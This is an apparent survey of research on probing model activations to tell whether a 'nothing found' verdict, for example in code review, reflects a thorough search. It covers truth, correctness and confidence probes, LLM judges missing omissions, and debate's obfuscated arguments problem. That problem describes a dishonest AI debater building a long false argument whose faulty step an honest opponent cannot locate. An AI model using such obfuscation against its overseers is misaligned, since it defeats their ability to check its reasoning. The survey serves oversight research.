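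The amount of searching is a poor measure of coverage. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* found that each further search added less new evidence, and that searches after about the sixteenth added almost none. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared four agents on 200 difficult web questions. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions for which an agent had gathered sufficient evidence, but at only 0.12 with the number of searches. Four agents are too few for these correlations to be reliable estimates, but a probe that detected only the amount of searching could misclassify a long, repetitive search as a thorough one.

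Agents can also give an empty search too much weight. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed from a search index every document that supported the right answer. Every model then did worse with the search tool than from memory. No search of that index could have found support, so *d* was zero and the failure should have had no effect. However, the agents could not have known that the index was incomplete, and the remaining documents included decoys, which may have misled them.

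A stricter approach is to write the coverage condition into the agent's rules. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, did this for an agent in a text-based household simulation, where a user may give it wrong information. The agent may conclude that an object is not in a given place only if:

1. it has inspected that place with an action the simulation allows,
2. the simulation has returned a complete list of what is there, and
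3. the object is not on the list.

In one example, the agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the user says that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent finds the cabinet closed, which is not evidence either way. It opens the cabinet and receives a list of the contents, a glass bottle and a plate. The saltshaker is not on the list, so the agent rejects the user's claim. It draws no conclusion about any other cabinet.

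With such inspections, the agent was right about all 972 of the users' claims, half of which were false. The setup ensures this because the lists are always complete and accurate. A version that sometimes relied on where objects had been in training games, instead of looking, made four mistakes in 340 cases. The rule is harder to apply to code, because opening a file shows the model the text but doesn't list its flaws, whereas opening a cabinet reveals everything in it. Reading all the code guarantees a sound "no" only if the model recognises every flaw it reads.

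Models often fail to abstain even when the search has clearly missed the evidence they need. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on political claims, giving them summaries of fact-checking articles that a retrieval system had selected. The prompt told the models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. The researchers counted the evidence as missing when the summaries did not include the article about that claim, and in those cases the models often failed to abstain. They typically abstained on fewer than 10% of all claims, and when they did, they often had the right summary.

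The models abstained almost twice as often on claims rated "Pants on Fire", the most blatant falsehoods, and retrieval also failed more often on those claims. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the models may be responding to signals of the failure. But the claims are unusual, which could also explain the difference, and when retrieval failed, a related article may sometimes have been enough to answer. Retrieval failed for only about 3% of claims, so the study has few relevant cases.

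### Probing for coverage

The arithmetic shows what a faithful internal representation of an empty-search judgment would have to contain. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(1 − *d*)

The last term is about −2.3 for a search with *d* = 0.9, −0.2 for one with *d* = 0.2, and zero for no search. A signal that is active only when the model has found something has the same value in all three cases. To tell them apart, the model needs a second variable that tracks how likely the search was to succeed. In the shopper's search for a durian, that variable is the belief that the shopper's nose works.

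No published study appears to have trained a probe to estimate how much of a question's scope a model has searched. The closest is *Knowing When to Stop* (2025), in which Xie, Wang and colleagues tried to make models stop reading a text once they had enough information to answer a question. They fed each text to a model in steps of 10% and labelled a portion "sufficient" if it included the whole passage needed for the answer. They then trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict this label. Combining the best heads gave F1 scores of 87.2% to 91.1% on four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

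Some of that score could come from position. The answers were spread fairly evenly through the texts, so portions that ended later were more likely to be sufficient. A rule that classified a portion as sufficient whenever it included more than half of the text would reach an F1 of about 75%. The probes scored much higher, so they probably detect something about the content as well.

But this signal tracks whether the text read so far contains the answer. If the answer isn't in the text, no portion is enough to answer the question, so an accurate probe gives the same reading after the first line as after the last. Like the unanswerability directions, it can't show whether a model that has found nothing has finished searching.

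Another candidate is the model's progress through its reasoning. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes can estimate how far a model is through its written reasoning, in tenths of its total length, though they do less well on long reasoning. It cautions that the probes may partly reflect token position and expected length. Even a perfect estimate of progress would not show that the search covered enough, since a model can be 90% of the way through its reasoning and have considered only one function.

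CROWN-Synth would be a good starting point for a coverage probe, because the members of an L3 pair differ only in the phrase that names the source. A researcher could train the probe on some kinds of source and test it on others, so it couldn't succeed by memorising phrases. The informative cases would be those where the model wrongly answers "no" from a highlights digest. If the probe still classified the coverage as partial, the model would have the information but fail to use it.

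A probe trained this way would detect the coverage that a text describes, which may be unrelated to the coverage of the model's own search. For agents, researchers can take the labels from logs of opened files, and could compare runs of equal length that covered different shares of a program. No such log exists when the model searches a single file already in its input, but a researcher could plant known flaws in many copies of the file and measure how often the model finds them under a given prompt. This rate estimates *d* directly, and the probe would have to predict it from the model's activations on the original file.

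## Conclusions reached in several steps, and how sure the model is

Truth probes work well on facts that a language model can recall in one lookup, such as that Paris is in France, but they may not work on conclusions that it has to reach in several steps. To judge that a file has no flaw, for example, the model has to examine each part, keep track of the results and combine them. Researchers have tested probes on multi-step conclusions mostly with counting and arithmetic.

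### Truth probes on counting and arithmetic

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built nine sets of true and false statements. Within each group, the statements take more and more steps to check. Some of these examples are slightly shortened:

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
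| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Recall two facts and combine them | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Make two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
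| A1 | Do one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Do two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Do three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

They tested two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. They trained a linear probe on each layer's activation at the end of the statement. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the probes performed poorly on the harder tasks in all four models.

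For F0 to F3, the probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onwards. For F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks, true and false statements separated only in later layers, and less cleanly. F3 belongs with the easy tasks because the model can check both cities without counting. When the researchers lengthened the list from two cities to three, the probe's AUROC dropped, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from having to count at all than from the length of the list.

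Probes also transferred poorly from easier to harder tasks. A probe trained on two-city counting scored 0.57 on five-city counting, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on five-city counting scored 0.82. The activations therefore contain information about whether the five-city statements are true, but the two-city probe does not detect it. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. The truth direction also accounts for much less of the variation in activations on F4 (about 1%) than on F0 (17%).

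The choice of layer also matters, especially for negative statements. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on F0 had an AUROC of about 0 on F1, meaning it scored nearly every false negated statement above every true one. This is the polarity effect described earlier. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general truth direction about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. A probe for "this file has no flaw" could therefore give reversed readings if it used too early a layer.

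Most truth probes use statements with no question attached, whereas a reviewer's prompt asks for a judgment. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for F0 to F2 became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Differently worded questions produced similar directions, and with a question in the prompt, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to F0, F1 and F2. Asking for a judgment may bring out a more general truth direction, but no prompt made probes transfer well to the five- and six-city tasks.

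"None of these cities is in Germany" is the zero case of the five-city task. It resembles an empty search because the model has to check every city and find no match. Poulis and colleagues balanced the statements across different counts but do not say whether those counts include zero. All their printed examples of the task use "exactly 2", and they give no separate results for zero, so their study does not show how well probes handle this case.

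The zero case could be easier than the others. One match is enough to make "none" false, so the model only needs to join five negated facts with "and", without keeping a running total. If probes did well on zero and poorly on two, keeping a total would seem to be the difficulty. If they did poorly on both, the difficulty would be combining the results of several checks, which every empty search requires.

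The study also did not measure whether the models could answer these questions. If the Llama model miscounts some lists, a probe that reads its verdict perfectly would still fail to match the correct labels for those lists, so 0.82 may understate how accurately a probe can read the verdict. The models also had to judge each statement without writing anything down, which is not how current models review code.

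### A readable count

A model may represent the count clearly even if a probe can't easily tell whether a statement about the count is true. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found a running count at every depth. In early layers, the probe's reading, rounded to a whole number, matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points.

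The models also use this count. The researchers copied the activations for the last eight to twelve items of one sequence into a run on another, leaving the text unchanged. The model then continued counting from exactly the first sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Copying activations from a sequence with the same count changed nothing.

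The true count can be readable from a model's internal representations even when the model gives the wrong one. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked models for the length of a list without letting them reason in writing first. When a model answered wrongly, a probe for the true count still did better than guessing. The evidence was stronger for Qwen and Gemma models than for OLMo and Llama models. Making the models write out the items one by one eliminated the failures.

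These results suggest that in a security review, a probe could look for "no flaw so far" after each function as well as for the final verdict. The model has less to combine after each function than at the end. If it has written "this function is safe" after each of ten functions, it can reach its conclusion by reading its notes. That should make the conclusion easier to probe, but the probe may then detect only what is already written in the notes.

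### Probes for whether an answer is right

Researchers have also trained probes to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Such a probe doesn't need a prepared statement, so it can be used throughout a long piece of reasoning. The idea goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, improved error detection by reading activations at the exact tokens that give the answer. They also found that such classifiers generalize only between tasks that need similar skills.

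Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this to models that write long chains of reasoning in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. These models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers used such words to divide the reasoning into chunks, each ending in an intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each answer with the correct one. They trained a small classifier on the last-layer activation at the end of each chunk to predict whether the answer was correct. A linear probe was often enough.

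They tested six reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and the harder AIME) and one set of logic puzzles (KnowLogic). On the kind of problem they were trained on, the probes generally had AUROCs above 0.7, and the best exceeded 0.9. Their probabilities were also usually realistic, so that about 80% of the answers they rated at 80% were correct. These are the AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1:

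| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH also worked on the other dataset, but they did worse on logic puzzles. Even where the AUROC did not fall much, the probabilities could be far off. On AIME, probes trained on the other datasets were wrong by 25 to 31 percentage points on average.

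Some of the signal appears before the answer. In the same Llama model, a probe predicted the correctness of the next intermediate answer with up to 79% accuracy. It was 14 points less accurate a tenth of the way through the chunk and 10 points less accurate halfway through. Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the reasoning once an answer seemed reliable, which cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but do not use that information well.

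In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar signal without training a classifier. They subtracted a model's activations at the start of its reasoning from those at the end, then checked whether the difference was closer to the average for 10,000 correct solutions or for 10,000 incorrect ones. On AIME 2024 problems, this method judged 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions correctly, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o reading the final write-ups. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the two methods were almost equally accurate, and *CLUE* recognised only 51.3% of the incorrect solutions.

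### What a correctness probe may detect instead

A teacher who expects wrong answers on hard problems will often be right without looking at the student's work, and a correctness probe could succeed in the same way. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin gave the model 599 logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of each answer, and the test excluded answers that a detector found had already stated a conclusion. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the eventual answer would be correct:

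| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How probable the model rated the tokens it wrote | 0.515 |
| A classifier that uses only word frequencies | 0.641 |
| The length of the question and of the proof it needs | 0.686 |
| The probe on the model's activations | 0.758 |
| A language model trained to judge the same text | 0.770 |

The probe is far better than token probabilities, but its advantage over the other predictors is much smaller. The comparison with the trained language model depends on how the answers are labelled. When Kirin labelled each answer by its first conclusion instead of its last, that model's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, so all these figures are imprecise.

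On 1,164 harder questions, simple facts about the question combined with token probabilities predicted correctness about as well as the probe did (0.681 against 0.683). Adding the probe to them raised the score to 0.734. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty.

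The probe may have been detecting haste. Kirin scored all 237 such pairs. In most of them, the conclusion came sooner in the wrong answer, and the probe was right on 76% of those pairs. It was right on only 52% of the rest. A word-frequency classifier did about as well as the probe when comparing answers to the same question, so the signs of haste were probably visible in the text. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive. Kirin also tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers, but none of the attempts worked.

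A probe that detects haste could still be useful in a security review, since an overseer would want to know when a model is about to write "no vulnerabilities found" after a hurried look. But it wouldn't flag a slow, careful review by a model that can't recognise the flaw.

Kirin's questions also involve something close to an empty search. "Unknown" is correct only if neither the statement nor its opposite follows from the facts and rules, so the model has to look for a proof either way and find none. Kirin reports that the activations at 48 tokens contain information about which of the three options is correct. A useful experiment would test whether they contain a signal specific to "unknown", and whether that signal grows stronger as the model rules out possible proofs.

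Another way to separate a model's judgment from the difficulty of a question is to train the probe on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered. Another model's activations were generally about as good as the model's own at predicting whether its answer would be correct.

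One reason is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so even a probe that only predicted the other model's success would usually be right. When the researchers tested the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on mathematics.

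The factual result fits the studies of known and unknown names, since each model has its own gaps in memory. The mathematics result is less encouraging for conclusions a model has to work out. However, these probes used activations from the question, before the model had done any reasoning, and a private signal might form only as the model works. It would be more informative to make the same comparison after a finished code review. If a second model's activations on the same file and review predicted correctness equally well, the probe would probably be detecting something about the file or the text.

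### "Confident there is none" and "not sure"

Even a perfect correctness probe would not show that a model had searched and found nothing. Here are five reviews that an overseer might want to distinguish:

| What happened | Verdict | Model's confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful search of a clean file | No flaw | High | Yes |
| No search of a clean file | No flaw | High | Yes |
| Search of a clean file that the model only half understands | No flaw | Low | Yes |
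| Search that misses an unfamiliar kind of flaw | No flaw | High | No |
| Search that finds a real flaw | Flaw | High | Yes |

A probe for correctness should give a high score to every review except the one that missed a flaw, and a probe for confidence should do so for every review except the one of the half-understood file. Neither probe distinguishes a careful search from no search, or a correct, confident "no flaw" from a correct, confident "flaw". Being unsure also differs from judging that there is no flaw, because uncertainty concerns the model's evidence rather than the file.

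*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows the problem in numbers. It measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when a researcher samples several answers to the same question. The researcher groups the answers that mean the same thing, calculates the share *p* of answers in each group, and computes

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If a model reviews the same file ten times and reports a flaw only once, the entropy of its answers is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. The entropy is the same if it reports a flaw nine times and no flaw once. If it reports no flaw all ten times, the entropy is zero, whether it searched carefully each time or just wrote its default ending.

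In 2024, researchers trained probes to predict semantic entropy from activations, which avoids generating many answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that these probes inherit the measure's main limitation, which is that low entropy does not reveal when a model is confidently wrong.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty from confidence in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. Uncertainty is how spread out the model's predictions are, and there is no external fact to check it against. Confidence is the model's belief that its answer is correct, which a researcher can compare with the truth. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question are all the same wrong answer, so the semantic entropy is low, but the model's activation lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe might therefore reveal doubt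 that repeated reviews would not, although this example is only an illustration.

A correctness probe with realistic probabilities could in principle separate a searched "no" from an unsearched one, because the searched one is more likely to be right. The size of the difference depends on how common flaws are. In the opening example, where one file in five has a flaw, a searched "no" is right about 98% of the time and an unsearched one 80%. If only one file in a hundred has a flaw, the figures are 99.9% and 99.0%. A probe would need a very large number of labelled reviews to learn such a small difference, so it makes more sense to label whether the model searched.

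The training examples also have to include cases where the model is unsure. According to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), a confidence probe will fail if all of its training questions are easy for the model, because the activations then contain no uncertainty for the probe to learn from. A set of short, obviously clean files would have this problem.

### How models represent confidence

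In 2026, researchers began to separate signals for confidence from signals for correctness inside the model. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B thousands of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by whether they were correct and whether the model was confident, measuring confidence by the entropy of its probabilities for the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

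They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active in one group than in another:

- *Uncertainty features* were more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones.
- *Incorrectness features* were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones.
- *Confounded features* passed both tests.

In Llama, the researchers found 700 uncertainty features, 255 incorrectness features and 102 confounded ones. They removed features by setting them to zero. Removing a single uncertainty feature in a late layer could reduce accuracy by 10 percentage points, while removing an incorrectness feature usually changed almost nothing. When they removed 55 of the confounded features together, accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%, but entropy fell by 75%, so the model became far more confident.

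The incorrectness features are the most relevant to a missed flaw, because they distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers. They suggest that a model's activations can differ between a wrong "no flaw" and a right one even if the model is equally sure of both. But the differences were small, and the category is not very stable. When Patel and colleagues included the middle half of the questions, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category, and most of the others became confounded. Late-layer features also track uncertainty well, which is unsurprising because the researchers measured uncertainty from the output that those layers produce.

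Some confident mistakes may be almost impossible to detect from a model's activations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. The activations for one kind of hallucination largely overlapped with those for correct answers, so standard detection methods failed on it. Another kind formed a distinct cluster and was easy to detect. If the same is true of code review, a probe might catch a "no flaw" verdict that the model made up but miss one based on a mistaken belief that a function is safe.

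Models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. They computed a confidence direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. Without steering, the model declined 28.2% of the time. Steering strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering strongly towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with strong steering towards low confidence and 53.7% with strong steering towards high confidence.

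The fifth option mixes "none" with "not sure". In the prompt, the researchers warned the model that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and told it to choose 5 if no answer seemed clearly correct. Choosing 5 could therefore mean "I checked all four and none is right" or "I can't tell which is right". Every question did have a correct answer, so "none of these" was never true. The researchers also selected the 50 questions by comparing the model's probability for its best answer with its probability for option 5. The resulting direction may partly represent a tendency to choose option 5, for either reason.

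A modified version could separate the two meanings by removing the correct answer from half of the questions and offering "none of these" and "I don't know" as separate options. If steering towards low confidence increased only "I don't know" answers, the direction would represent doubt. If steering increased both answers, the direction would be a poor guide to whether the model had judged that its search found nothing.

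Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer. The probes explained 58% of the variation in the confidence implied by the model's output probabilities, and 39% in the confidence it stated when asked. But they predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. The activations therefore contained much more information about how sure the model was than about whether it was right. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the probes detected almost no confidence signal, so the signal must form as the model processes the options.

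Other results also suggest that a model's confidence becomes easier to measure as it works. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes were generally better calibrated after a model had solved a problem than before. The probes also outperformed the model's stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 in AUROC on factual recall and logical reasoning.

A model's stated confidence may be a particularly poor guide to whether a negative verdict is reliable. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a trained probe could detect whether a model's ongoing computation was using corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence depended mostly on whether the final output looked plausible. "No vulnerabilities found" looks plausible for almost any file, so a model that judges its own reviews this way would report high confidence even if something had gone wrong during the search.

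## Judging that an argument or a safeguard has no flaw

"There is no hard-coded password in this file" is either true or false. "The proof has no gap" and "the safeguard is adequate" also depend on a standard, because a reviewer has to decide how serious a problem must be to count. A mathematician may notice that a proof leaves a routine calculation to the reader and still accept it, while a proof-checking program rejects the proof because of the same missing step.

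A reviewer who calls a safeguard adequate claims that every weakness the search found is minor enough to accept and that the search is unlikely to have missed a serious one. Suppose two models review the same safeguard and find nothing serious, and each search lowers the risk of a serious weakness from 30% to about 4%, as in the earlier example. A model that tolerates a 5% risk should call the safeguard adequate, but a model that tolerates only 1% should not. A probe that detected only the result of the search would give the same reading for both models.

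Models seem to differ in their standards. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two leading models graded how serious it would be to omit the same details from a medical note. Their agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric, although they also graded different details.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

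That study, from August 2026, is about AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors. The usual check is an *LLM judge*, a second model that compares the note with the transcript.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy with one error. In 298 copies, they removed a fact that the transcript establishes, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In the other 202, they added or altered something. They tested eight versions of a judge, varying whether they asked it about missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked once or eight times. They also tested other judges, including one that the lead author's company, Composo, uses in production.

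The main measure is how often a judge scores the flawed copy below the complete one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice a judge sees one note without its twin. The first two rows below are versions of the ordinary judge, and the other two methods list the facts before checking them:

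| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If half of all notes have an omission, a note that passes the scored judge still has a 49.5% chance of having one, and a note that passes the last method still has about a 40% chance.

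The ordinary judges answered without reasoning first, which made them weaker. When the researchers gave one of them a large reasoning budget, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. Its score on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between the two scores did not close.

### Turning an absence into a list of checks

The two better methods replace the question "is anything missing?" with many narrower ones. In the fact-by-fact method, a model lists the important facts using only the transcript. The judge then checks whether the note records each one. An answer of "absent" still means the search found nothing, but the judge is now searching a short text for one named item. This gives it something specific to match, much as markers did for the gaps in AbsenceBench.

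The list explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers put the list in the prompt but still asked for one overall score, the judge's result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Detecting omissions also depends on how the verdicts are combined. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. A rule that flags a note if any critical fact is absent worked better. On the smaller set, it caught 20.6% of omissions while flagging 2.1% of complete notes, whereas thresholding the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

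Changing the standard changed the results, even though the verdicts on individual facts stayed the same. When the rule also counted facts of medium importance, detection rose to 59.0%, but the rule now flagged 35.7% of complete notes. A doctor who graded ten of the facts behind the original flags considered all ten medically relevant, but called only one critical at first and six after discussing the context.

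Neither method worked well when a fact missing from one section still appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when the summary mentioned a finding that the examination section no longer recorded. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the rule flagged none. A safety plan could have the same defect if its overview says that staff can shut the system down but no later section explains how.

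A reviewer can use a similar list to confirm that a safeguard specifies who receives the alarm, how quickly they must act, and what happens if they are away. But while the transcript contains every fact that the note should record, no document contains every way a safeguard could fail, so the list can't rule out an attack that nobody thought to include.

### How often models pass flawed solutions

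A proof sometimes fails because it omits a step, but often because a step it states is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice stated errors. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with expert judgments of whether each is correct. A model labels each solution "correct" or "flawed" and, in most of the tests, explains the error. Another model then compares that explanation with the expert's.

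The 2025 version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues shows how often each model made each kind of mistake. In every cell below, the first figure is the share of flawed solutions the model passed, and the second is the share of correct solutions it rejected:

| Model | Medicine | Science | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% / 0% | 32% / 46% | 15% / 35% | 36% / 29% |
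| GPT-4o | 52% / 2% | 25% / 34% | 18% / 29% | 42% / 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% / 6% | 4% / 62% | 6% / 47% | 10% / 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% / 5% | 8% / 42% | 5% / 32% | 7% / 19% |
| o3-mini | 22% / 0% | 4% / 45% | 1% / 23% | 2% / 4% |

Half of the solutions to the science problems were flawed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally accurate overall (70% and 67%), but Claude was much stricter. About 27% of the solutions GPT-4o passed were flawed, compared with 10% of those Claude passed. So a pass from one model can deserve much more trust than a pass from another model with similar accuracy.

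A model can also reject a solution for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 24% of the flawed medical solutions but described the expert's error in only 5%. Medicine is a difficult case because the clinicians often disagreed about whether a solution was flawed.

The 2026 version adds newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best F1 scores for recognising correct solutions were 94% in medicine, 80% in science, 87% in mathematics and 98% in programming. These models date from spring 2025, and current ones probably do better.

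The hardest test used arguments that reach the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and a human programmer did so in 26%. The human score was low partly because of disagreement about what the fault was. A flawed proof of a true theorem poses the same difficulty, because a truth probe could correctly classify the theorem as true without revealing the gap in its proof.

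### When nobody can find the faulty step

*FindTheFlaws* relies on experts to identify what is wrong with a solution, but sometimes nobody can identify it. This problem arose in research on *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it, so the honest side tends to win.

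In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument for a false conclusion in which the honest debater can't find the wrong step, despite knowing that the conclusion is wrong.

A debater is arguing about the last digit of a number's smallest prime factor. The number is too large for anyone to factor, and its smallest prime factor is also very large, so that factor must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The debater claims that it doesn't end in 1, doesn't end in 3 and doesn't end in 7, and therefore ends in 9. If the four endings are equally likely, each of the three claims has a 75% chance of being right, but the conclusion has a 75% chance of being wrong.

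Longer arguments make this worse. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and the honest debater doesn't know which, each step looks 99% likely to be right, so a judge who examines any one step will probably find nothing wrong. Similarly, if an honest reviewer is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reviewer who reports finding no faulty step is therefore claiming much less than that the argument is sound.

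The problem also came up in practice. In informal exercises with physics questions, human experts could generally construct such an argument for a false answer, and an equally good expert couldn't locate the error. Researchers have proposed several replies:

- The honest debater can argue that the argument as a whole is of a suspicious kind. But the reason may be a feel for similar problems, such as a sense that this approach tends to get messy, and that is hard to justify to a judge.
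- *Imitative generalisation* tries to express what a model has learned from data in a form that people can inspect and use. It is meant for this sort of knowledge, which comes from patterns and not from step-by-step reasoning.
- *Prover-estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, no longer requires the honest side to find the false step. One model divides a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome.

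The 100-step argument would probably not meet that last condition. Raising each step from 99% to 100% takes the conclusion from 37% to certain.

Obfuscated arguments would be useful for testing a probe because a model may doubt their conclusions without having found a bad step. In an ordinary flawed proof, a model that doubts the conclusion has usually found a bad step, so a probe could be detecting either the doubt or the discovery. A probe that detected doubt about an obfuscated argument could help an overseer even if the model couldn't explain the doubt.

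### Inside models that act as judges

Researchers have probed evaluative judgments mainly in models that grade other models' writing. These graders tend to give high ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by having them rate answers one at a time. The answers came from pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50% of pairs and the same score in about 42%. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that models give high ratings by default because most answers look good in isolation. This would fit the missing-signal hypothesis, in which approval is the absence of a noticed flaw, but the study did not test the hypothesis.

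They also asked the model "is this response good?" and used its probability of answering "yes" as a rating, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a verdict of "adequate". This rating generally worked at least as well as written scores for choosing between two answers. It was worse for rating a single answer, because the probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Their probes recovered useful information about quality when a model's output probabilities were unreliable, but they trained these probes to predict quality ratings, not the model's "yes" answer.

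*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing whether approval has its own signal. Two 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers read the activations just before each score and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated high than on those they had rated low, or the reverse.

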